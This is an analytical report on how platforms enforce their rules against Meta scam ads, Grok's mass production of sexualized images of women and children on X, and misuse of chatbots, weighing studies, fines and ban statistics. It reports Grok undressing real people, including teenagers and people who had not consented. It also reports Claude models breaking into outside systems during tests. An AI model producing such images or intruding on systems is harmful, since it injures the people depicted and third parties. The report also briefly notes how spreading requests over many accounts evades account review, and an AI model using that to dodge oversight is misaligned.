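A threatened fine has this effect only if the company expects to pay it. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, or nearly $150,000 each, which is close to what staff had feared per ad. Since there were only four violations, either Meta ran hardly any scam ads from unverified advertisers, or the government punished only a few of them.

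### How scam ads could fall by both 29% and 96%

Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported declines of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for impersonation ads. The two sets of figures measure different things, so both can be right.

The most obvious difference is that Meta's figure covers scam ads in general, while the ministry's cover two types that the government had particularly targeted. Suppose Taiwan had 1,000 scam ads, 250 for investment scams and 750 for other kinds, such as fake shops. If the investment scam ads fell by 96%, to 10, and the others fell only to 700, the total would fall by 29%, to 710.

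The two figures also cover different periods. Meta measured an immediate effect, whereas the ministry described the result of about a year of stricter regulation. During that time Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and partnered with companies to detect scams. Even if both figures described the same ads, verification might have caused only a small part of the decline. If it had reduced 100 scam ads to 71, the other measures would have had to remove 67 more to reach a total decline of 96%.

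The starting points may also have been different. A decline measured from the worst month of a scam wave is larger than one measured from the previous year's average. Some scammers may also have switched from investments to another kind of fraud, which would lower the ministry's first figure without protecting anyone. And the ministry had an interest in showing that its law worked. Meta's 29% is the better estimate of what verification does by itself, though it is the highest result from the company's tests.

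Another of Meta's analyses helps explain why the effect was not larger. It found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those that had submitted their details. If this compares total amounts, a third of the problematic ads came from advertisers that had already identified themselves, so verification could have removed at most the other two thirds. It would remove less if some of the unverified scammers passed the check and kept advertising.

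Singapore also seems to have found that verification was not enough. In February 2024 its police reported that more than 90% of people defrauded through social media had met the scammer on Facebook or Instagram. After Reuters asked about Meta's documents, the authorities said they would broaden the existing checks, in part by requiring facial recognition to stop scammers from impersonating public figures. They also asked Meta for a formal explanation.

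### Where the blocked ads went

Many advertisers on Meta target several countries with one campaign, and Meta's software decides where to show the ads. If a campaign targets Taiwan, Canada and Australia and the advertiser has not passed Taiwan's identity check, Meta stops showing the ads in Taiwan. The software then spends the remaining budget on showing them more often in Canada and Australia. This is called displacement, which means that violations move elsewhere when enforcement tightens in one place.

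In March 2025, Meta's staff wrote that in their experiments, the revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan had moved to the other countries the advertisers were targeting. They added, "This would go for harm as well," and concluded that unless Meta verified advertisers everywhere, it would mostly be moving scams to other countries.

The documents do not include a figure for how much of the harm moved elsewhere, but the worldwide reduction in scam ads depends heavily on it. Suppose users in Taiwan saw 1,000 scam ads a day and verification reduced that by 290. If none of the blocked ads moved, the worldwide total would also fall by 290. If 80% of them moved, people elsewhere would see 232 more and the total would fall by only 58, though Taiwan's own statistics would be the same in both cases.

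Displacement can also mislead researchers who compare Taiwan with a country that did not change its rules. Such a comparison is normally a sensible way to separate a law's effect from a general trend. But if the law made scam ads fall from 100 to 71 in Taiwan and rise from 100 to 110 in the other country, the researchers would conclude that it had prevented 39 ads in Taiwan, when it had prevented 29 there and caused 10 elsewhere.

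The same mechanism kept the cost of national rules low for Meta, which recovered much of the revenue it lost in Taiwan by showing the ads to other people. It also suited a plan that executives presented to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, according to one of the earlier Reuters articles, reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. They proposed concentrating on countries where they feared regulation soon. If enforcement there pushed scam ads abroad, the ads would tend to end up in countries where regulators were paying less attention.

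Meta staff prepared notes for Zuckerberg warning that countries that received the displaced scams would probably respond with their own rules. Reuters could not establish whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

### What it would cost to verify everyone

Meta could have kept scam ads from shifting between countries by verifying advertisers everywhere. Staff thought they could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could also reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that reduction would be as much as $7.9 billion a year.

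The lost revenue could therefore have cost Meta much more than the checks. Some of it would have come from honest businesses that did not bother to send in their documents, and some from scammers. Meta had already set targets to cut the share of its revenue from banned ads by 4.3 percentage points by 2027. If most of the advertisers that verification drove away were scammers, Meta would have lost much of the 4.8% sooner than planned, but it had already decided to give that revenue up.

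Meta estimated in one internal analysis that doing nothing could also cost it up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' losses from scams. That is nearly as much as the highest estimates of verification's costs combined, but Meta would pay it only if those laws passed. In mid-2024 staff described even a worldwide duty to verify all advertisers as a "black swan", meaning a very unlikely catastrophe.

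Meta also sold verification to businesses for up to $349.99 a month, which included a badge, an identity check and better customer support. Managers worried that fewer businesses would buy it if everyone had to be verified.

By November 2024, some staff wanted Meta to voluntarily verify all advertisers, so that it could set its own timetable and definition of verification. The company planned to announce this in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Staff recorded that the leadership had changed its mind but did not record the reason.

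Google had announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta asked a company that did checks for Google what they would cost. The company quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which one document describes as too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its checks took too long.

In April 2025 Meta's staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. They gave no reason, and Google may also have had better detection, so their conclusion is only weak evidence that verification made the difference.

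### What Meta and regulators did in 2026

Meta then moved part of the way towards Google's policy. In *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), published in March, Meta said that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% at the time of the announcement and 55% in 2024. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said that verification worked best as part of a "risk-based approach". It said the checks would cover the riskiest categories and the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

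Meta's 90% refers to revenue, so it is not comparable with Google's figure, which refers to advertisers. If the largest tenth of advertisers spent 90% of the money, Meta could reach its goal by verifying only that tenth. *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (Haberler, 2026) reports that Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said in November 2026 that 50% of Meta's advertisers were verified. That figure may refer only to Türkiye.

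The unverified tenth could also include nearly all banned ads, which by Meta's own rough estimate brought in about the same share of its revenue in 2024. Whether they end up there depends on how well Meta can tell a harmless small business from a scammer posing as one. That is hardest with new accounts, which have no history. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they are created.

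Taiwan fined Meta again in August 2026, imposing two fines of NT$5 million (roughly $160,000) each on the same day. One was over the labelling of AI-generated images of people in ads, and the other was over Meta's duty to deal with scam ads. According to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*, a Taiwanese news report, Meta replied that it had handled more than 99% of the web addresses reported to it within the required 24 hours. That figure does not cover scam ads that nobody reported.

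Opposition legislators in Taiwan think the government is too lenient. According to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, they put the average fine at NT$31,000 (about $1,000) per case, although the law allows up to NT$100 million. The average would be about that low if, for example, the government fined one case in 160 NT$5 million and didn't fine the rest. If Meta expects this treatment, each additional scam ad costs it far less than the $180,000 that once made leaving Taiwan look cheaper.

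The legislators also pointed out that fraud had cost people in Taiwan NT$164.3 billion (about $5 billion) in two years and that 90% of scam ads were on Meta's platforms. That total probably includes many frauds that did not begin with an ad, so it does not disprove the ministry's figures of 96% and 94%. But scammers were still targeting Taiwan. 蘇 (2026), in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*, reported that Meta had removed more than 3.1 million scam ads there between January and mid-July and disabled over 40,000 advertising accounts.

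Meta also agreed to extend verification in Poland after the country put pressure on it. In August, Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million for failing to deal with fraudulent ads despite repeated reports (Dunya News, *Poland asks EU to fine Meta €250 million, urges action against scams*, 2026). By early September, Meta had agreed to verify advertisers of financial services in Poland and to improve its detection of fraud there (Yeni Akit, *Polonya resti çekti Meta geri adım attı*, 2026). If Meta's software works as it did in Taiwan, some of the ads it blocks in Poland will reach people in other countries instead.

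A rule for the whole European Union would at least prevent scam ads from moving from one member country to another. In its preliminary findings, the European Commission suggested identity checks, which could have that effect. It also suggested that Meta and banks warn each other about suspected scams.

In a February letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), US members of Congress asked Meta what federal standards might be needed against scams. Campaigners are also lobbying individual states. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Check My Ads supports a model bill, the SAFE Platforms Act, and wants platforms to verify every advertiser. The group argues that without a common standard, scammers move from one platform to another. A state law covering all platforms would make that harder, but scammers could still advertise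 to people in other states.

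## Grok's sexualized images and two attempts to count them

In the advertising cases, platforms had to find forbidden material made by outsiders, but at the end of 2025 X's own chatbot, Grok, began making it. Grok was developed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X, formerly Twitter, in January 2026. Users can ask Grok's public X account to alter a photo, and it posts the new picture publicly. From late December, users flooded it with requests to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

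The companies' written rules already covered much of this. xAI's November 2025 terms, which Davidson and colleagues surveyed, prohibited endangering children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that X said in mid-January it continued to have "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, "non-consensual nudity, and unwanted sexual content".

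### From one-click editing to a partial block

The surge began on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced a feature that let people edit any image on X with one click. Two days later he shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted Grok's images using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it, about 14 times as many.

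X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account threatened consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

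That block applied to Grok's account on X. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people in images.

### How the two estimates were made

In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. The researchers used an AI tool to classify the images, counting one as sexualized if it realistically showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. They also used software to flag possible images of children, then checked by hand that the person was clearly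 under 18.

The tool classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualized, or 65%. Applying that share to all the images gives about 3 million sexualized images, or 190 a minute. The researchers found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, about 0.5% of the sample. That scales up to 23,338 such images, or one every 41 seconds. Each of the 101 represents about 231 images on X, so chance alone could have made this estimate roughly a fifth too high or too low.

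The tool had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that were in fact sexualized, with recall, the share of sexualized images that the tool flagged. Both must have been high, but the score doesn't show whether the tool flagged too many images or too few, so the 65% could be several points off. The number of children is more likely to be too low, because the hand check removed images that the software had wrongly picked out but could not add any that the software had missed.

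Conger and colleagues analysed many more images, 525,000 that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to detect women and another to classify images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, were probably sexualized images of women. They do not explain in the article how they chose the 525,000 from the millions of images posted that week. If the choice was not random, the larger sample does not make their estimate more reliable than one based on 20,000 random images.

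A third count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers the beginning of the surge. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January for the research group AI Forensics and had one of Google's Gemini models describe them, but did not try to estimate a total for all of X.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the classified images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
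| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual situation or revealing clothing, including swimwear | Women in images that a model judged sexual | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

### Why one estimate is 3 million and the other 1.8 million

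Most of the gap arises because the Times team counted only women, whereas the nonprofit also counted men and children. According to The Independent, almost two million of the nonprofit's three million images showed women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the Times estimate of at least 41%. In Bouchaud's data, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women, which is again about 43% of the total.

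The close agreement is partly luck, because the definitions differed. The nonprofit's definition counts an ordinary beach photo as sexualized. The Times team used a model to classify images and described its estimate as conservative, which suggests it left out doubtful cases. The nonprofit's two extra days, 29 and 30 December, made little difference, adding only about 200,000 images.

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a count by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, of roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December, far below the nonprofit's 190 a minute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Copyleaks counted only the images in the stream it was watching and tried to count only nonconsensual ones. It also called its estimate conservative.

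### What the counts leave out

None of the three counts measures how many images broke the rules. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the users' requests or the original photos, so it could not tell whether the people pictured had consented, whether a photo was already sexualized before Grok changed it, or whether there was an original photo at all. An image counts the same whether a woman asked Grok to change the colour of her own bikini or a stranger used Grok to undress her.

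Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, although the nonprofit's figure for children is an estimate, not a minimum. It includes children in swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. But the sample contained only images on X, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes more extreme pictures, including some of topless girls, that people on a dark web forum said they had made with Grok.

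Bouchaud examined what users asked for in 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. At least a quarter of the posts requested an image, and common words in these requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". About 95% of the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. This suggests that people seldom asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves, but these percentages cover all mentions of Grok, including ordinary questions.

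The individual cases are clearer. Several teenagers had posted photos of themselves with harmless requests such as "depict me as a ballerina". Other users replied asking Grok for sexual versions, and Grok produced them. One photo can attract many such requests, so the number of images also doesn't show how many people they harmed.

The estimates measure how common sexualized images were among those Grok published. They do not give an enforcement rate, because requests that Grok refused produced no images to count. Similarly, the count of cloaked ads on Google did not show how many Google had already rejected.

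The nonprofit checked what had happened to the 101 images of children. According to Holyrood, 29 were still public on 15 January. The other 72, or 71%, were gone by then, one to two and a half weeks after Grok made them. If the same share of all such images had disappeared, about 6,700 were still online. The 71% is the closest figure to an enforcement rate in this episode, but it covers only removal after publication and leaves out any images that X removed before the nonprofit drew its sample.

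### Where enforcement broke down

Unclear wording was a small part of the problem, and the rule on sexual images of children was never in doubt. A woman in a digitally added bikini is not nude, so a rule against non-consensual nudity may not cover the image, although a rule against unwanted sexual content should. X addressed this in January by naming bikinis explicitly. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

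Violations should have been easy to detect because users made their requests to Grok in public and in plain words, unlike cloakers, who hide the real page from the reviewer. One user wrote "put her in a tiny black bikini" under a teenager's photo. Bouchaud also found a request to replace a Nazi flag with the flag of ISIS, and concluded from such cases that xAI did too little to filter requests.

Consent is harder to judge, because a photo doesn't show what the person in it has agreed to. Grok could still refuse requests to undress someone in another user's photo by treating them as nonconsensual. Missing information also doesn't explain every failure. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualized images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

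X was also slow to choose an effective action. An AI provider can refuse a request before any image exists, but X began by threatening to punish users afterward. It then restricted the feature to paying users, who could keep using it for about five more days. Like Meta's higher prices for suspected scammers, this restriction reduced the volume of abuse without prohibiting it. When X blocked the edits, users could still turn to Grok's app or website. Indicator reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, people had already used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

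xAI seems to have put few people on the problem. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service annually, but none of its three reports so far assessed Grok. One of them classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

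The surge may also have benefited X. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

### Later tests still produced such images

Outsiders kept finding failures after the January restrictions. In June, *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research showing that users could still make deepfake nudes with Grok, although xAI had said it had dealt with the misuse. The same month, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still online on Grok's platform. A better filter on new requests would not have removed those existing images.

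In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok had enabled users to make child sexual abuse material. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, adds that The New York Times found users still sharing such material on X, including images that authorities had already flagged. Known images are the easiest to catch because software can compare uploads with a list of them.

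These findings show that the restrictions were incomplete, but not how often they failed. To show the failure rate, a tester would have to publish both how many requests Grok fulfilled and how many it refused. X has also made outside research harder. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the company blocked a study of such images by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems. Marsh also says the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

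### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can test Grok itself, and in February it announced an audit using accounts and devices it controls, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. Such a test could record Grok's refusals, which the outside counts could not include.

British law treats an AI-generated image shared on a social network like any other post but, according to *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the law doesn't cover some chatbots that people use privately. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The investigation therefore concerns X, although users could also make the images in xAI's own app.

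The one fault Ofcom had found by October was that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet decided whether X broke the law. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

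The European Commission had also not yet decided its investigation on 3 December, when it announced its preliminary findings against Meta. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week. Vergnolle doubts that another ban will help much if the EU does not enforce its existing rules, and argues that those rules already required X to assess and reduce the risks from Grok.

People whose photos Grok altered have sued xAI. In November, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that several plaintiffs blamed the chatbot for naked images based on photos taken when they were children. xAI has in turn tried to hold users responsible. It sued one user in July over abuse material made with Grok, according to Masnick and Bode of the technology blog Techdirt.

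Police have also arrested several people for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects such reports. X therefore acted on some violations, but its reports came after Grok had made the images.

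## Chatbot usage policies, outside tests and account bans

Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because it posted them publicly, but most chatbots answer in private, so outsiders have to test them by sending their own requests. They still can't see the software that scores those requests, the staff who review accounts or the bans that follow, unless the company chooses to report on them.

### From a refused request to a banned account

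An AI company can stop a violation at several points. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. Classifiers may score the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user reads it, and block either one. Later, software or staff may review an account's activity over days or weeks, and the company may then warn, restrict or ban the user.

Later checks can draw on more information. If someone asks a chatbot for a short, enthusiastic review of a toaster, there is little reason for the model to refuse or for a classifier to flag the request. If the same account requests 400 such reviews, each in the voice of a different customer, a check of the account's history can reveal a fake review business, which Anthropic's rules prohibit, but by then the user already has most of the reviews.

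OpenAI described its own version of this system in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Classifiers looked for content that might break the rules, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right things. Staff also investigated unusual traffic from developers' software to learn about new kinds of abuse. Users who repeatedly sent forbidden requests could receive a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Someone who sent only one such request might therefore have been refused an answer but kept their account without a warning or suspension.

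In its current policy, Anthropic describes a similar combination of automatic safeguards, which block some outputs immediately, and a Safeguards Team, which monitors use and can act against accounts. The company also promises to tell the authorities if it detects child sexual abuse material or a child at imminent risk of abuse. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the team works with outside experts to test how robust the company's models are on topics the policy covers.

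According to Google's 2025 documentation, developers using the Gemini interface (API) could choose how strictly to filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but could not turn off the protections against content that endangers children.

### Why one policy has several levels of enforcement

Anthropic's autumn 2026 update divides its usage policy into three parts. The first contains prohibitions that apply to everyone. The second sets conditions for high-risk uses, such as medical advice or decisions about loans, and the third adds guidelines for products such as public chatbots and services for children. *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) reports that the update also added a rule against planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on, and removed automated publishing from the high-risk list.

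All these rules are part of the same contract, but Anthropic can observe violations of some much more easily than others:

| Rule | What Anthropic would need to know | Whether the conversation shows it |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual content about children | What the user asked for and what Claude wrote | Usually |
| No networks of fake independent websites to influence AI answers | Who owns the sites that publish the text | Only if the user reveals the plan |
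| Public chatbots must tell users that they are AI | What the customer's website displays | Often not |
| A qualified person must review high-risk recommendations | What the customer's staff did after Claude answered | No |

The last rule is the hardest to check. An insurer may use Claude to recommend whether to pay a claim. The policy lets the insurer pay without human review, but a qualified person must review a recommendation to reject the claim before the insurer acts on it. The request and Claude's answer are the same whether or not an expert then reviews the case, so Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only from a complaint, a lawsuit or an employee of the insurer.

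Enforcement also varies with the customer and the product. A company can add instructions and filters around the model in its own app. A developer who builds a product on the same model through the API may not get all of those protections. Anthropic also treats its verified users and some of its government customers differently.

The companies also test their own models with weaker safeguards. In 2026, three Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, because a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, reports in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that Anthropic said its standard safeguards would have blocked the break-ins. If so, the incidents are poor evidence of what a customer could have done with the same models, though they still harmed outsiders.

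### Wrong answers about how to vote

The same question about levels of protection arose before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

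These errors aren't violations by users. Anthropic prohibits people from using Claude to generate false information about voting procedures, but a voter who asks for a registration deadline and gets the wrong date hasn't broken any rule. The 14% therefore measures how reliable the chatbots and their safeguards were, not how many people the companies caught spreading election lies.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The objection is reasonable, since most voters use the app, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. If the missing safeguards had caused most of the errors, Claude should have done clearly better there.

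The API results would matter even if the app had done better, because a local newspaper might use the API to build an election helper on Claude, and its readers would depend on whatever protections the newspaper had added. A tester could measure how much the app's safeguards help by putting the same questions to the same model through the app and the API on the same day and comparing the error rates.

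### How researchers tested 782 custom chatbots

The most direct large test of OpenAI's rules concerns custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose. Builders write instructions and can add documents or connect outside services, but the underlying model stays the same. They can publish their chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store after a partly automated, partly manual review. Other users cannot see the instructions, so they have to judge a custom GPT by how it behaves.

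In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated the whole test. Their software searched the store for chatbots for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. It wrote test questions to suit each chatbot's description and the relevant rule, sent them and recorded the answers. A language model then judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. The questions were direct requests, without the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's refusals.

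Of the 782 chatbots, 58.7%, or about 459, gave at least one answer that broke the rules. The researchers chose this measure because they wanted to know whether a chatbot could produce forbidden content, and they did not try to estimate how often it would. If each chatbot had answered ten questions, for example, the share of all answers that broke the rules could have been anywhere from 5.9%, if each failing chatbot failed only once, to 58.7%, if each failed every time.

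Counting a chatbot as failing after a single bad answer also magnifies the judge's mistakes. The judge agreed closely with human labels, with an F1 score of 0.975. But a judge that wrongly flagged only 1% of acceptable answers would still flag nearly 10% of compliant chatbots over ten questions. Errors at that rate would explain only a small part of the 58.7% result, so the true figure could be a few percentage points lower.

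The choice of categories matters more. The researchers tested three categories in which they had reason to expect violations, and a chatbot that suggests recipes, for example, has far fewer opportunities to break a rule. *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, nevertheless applies the result to custom assistants in general.

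*GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a broader search, produced a very different number. It collected 755,297 custom GPTs over eight months and identified 2,051, about 0.27%, that people had built or used for forbidden purposes. The researchers combined scores from a language model with human review to look for ten kinds of forbidden use. Their software held 28,464 conversations, so it talked to at most 4% of the chatbots, and the 2,051 are best read as a minimum. The search could easily have missed a chatbot with an innocent-looking description, even one that might have failed a direct question in the smaller study.

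Neither study measures OpenAI's enforcement rate, because chatbots that the company rejected before publication never appeared in the store, just as ads that Facebook rejected never appeared in its Ad Library. The studies show only that many chatbots that violated the policies were published in the store.

### Why reviewing custom chatbots was not enough

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the custom GPTs with their underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of the violations came from the behaviour of these models, and customisation tended to make existing weaknesses worse. This limits what a review of the store can achieve. A builder might in good faith instruct a chatbot to help students with their assignments, and a reviewer would find nothing to object to in those instructions, but the chatbot would still write a whole essay because the underlying model does.

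Part of the problem is that OpenAI's rules for the store covered more than dangerous content. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that bans on romantic companionship and on ghostwriting for students reflect what a platform chooses to host. A developer that trains a model mainly to refuse help with weapons or malware may not have taught it to refuse to write a love letter. The company can close the gap by changing the model's training, adding a classifier or dropping the rule.

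Some violations were visible without testing. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) described "AI girlfriends" that openly offered what OpenAI prohibited. Rodriguez and colleagues later searched the store for "girlfriend" and still found such chatbots. These cases are stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the 58.7%, since the forbidden purpose was in the name and OpenAI could have run the same search. According to the OECD, the company removed some of the chatbots as a result of the study, so it evidently could act once someone had pointed them out.

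### Tests that use a different set of rules

Other researchers have tested models against rules that no provider wrote. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) used ten short policies, on subjects such as copyright and the abuse of children and animals, and generated 25 adversarial prompts for each. Testing every model against the same rules makes it easier to compare companies. But with only 25 prompts per policy, one answer changes a model's score on that policy by four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. A model can also violate one of these policies while complying with its own provider's.

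*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) took its rules from the models, asking each one to describe its policy in 45 categories of harm, including when it would refuse, when it would comply and whether a fictional or professional setting would change its answer. Testers can compare these descriptions with what each model does to see whether it is consistent, which is useful to someone who relies on its description. But a model could pass this test and still break its provider's policy if its description allowed something the provider forbids and it then helped with it.

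Tests of this kind can break the rules. Anthropic prohibits deliberately trying to get around its safeguards, including by instructing a model to produce harmful outputs, unless it has given prior permission. Asking for permission reveals which account is running the test, but a researcher who doesn't ask may lose the account partway through. The direct questions that Rodriguez and colleagues used reduce this problem because they resemble what an ordinary user might type.

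### What a count of bans leaves out

Outsiders depend almost entirely on the companies for information about the later stages of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse that describe who was behind it, what they tried to do and how the company responded. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. These reports help investigators at other companies look for the same people and methods, but they contain little information about how much misuse the company missed.

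A "network" is also an awkward unit, because it can consist of one person with three accounts or a government office with hundreds. Counts of banned accounts avoid that problem but lack most of the numbers needed to interpret them:

| Published number | Missing number | What the two would show together |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned for violations | All accounts that broke the rules | The enforcement rate |
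| Accounts banned | Bans that were mistakes | Precision |
| Accounts banned | People behind those accounts | How often violators return |
| Networks described in reports | All networks the company found | How typical the published cases are |

Appeals provide only limited information about how many bans are mistaken, because users who appeal may differ from those who don't. Suppose a company bans a million accounts, 50,000 of the users appeal and 2,000 win. The company could point out that it reversed only 0.2% of its bans, while a critic could apply the 4% success rate of appeals to all the bans and estimate that 40,000 were wrong. The true number depends on how many of the 950,000 users who did not appeal were wrongly banned. Spammers with thousands of automatically created accounts have little reason to appeal, which would make the critic's estimate too high. But many honest users may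 not appeal either, especially if they can switch to a competitor in five minutes.

Bans for different reasons also need separate counts. If a company blocks 900,000 fake accounts at sign-up and bans 100,000 people for what they asked a chatbot to do, the total of one million mostly measures its defence against spam. A fall to 500,000 the next year could mean that fewer spammers tried to register, even if the company banned twice as many people for their requests.

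### Returning users and resold access

A ban count can rise because bans don't work. Suppose that every time a company bans someone, there is a probability *r* that the person opens a new account, breaks the rules again and gets caught again. The expected number of bans per person is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

If nobody returns after being banned, 1,000 violators produce 1,000 bans. If half return after each ban and are banned again, the total is 2,000, and if 90% do, it is 10,000. The company's report would look most impressive in the last case, where its bans did the least to stop people. Returning users whom the company fails to recognise add more violations but no bans.

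Anthropic's policy prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection, which protects account reviews in particular. A user who sends 100 forbidden requests from one account will stand out, but the same requests spread evenly over 50 accounts come to only two each. If a company acts only after an account's fifth flagged request, none of the 50 will reach the limit.

Resellers make this easier. A reseller obtains accounts, sometimes with stolen payment details, and passes customers' requests through them for a fee. Anthropic now explicitly prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them. An AI company may mistake dozens of strangers for one busy customer, or one attacker for many unrelated people. If it bans an account, the reseller can move its customers to another account, perhaps without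 their noticing.

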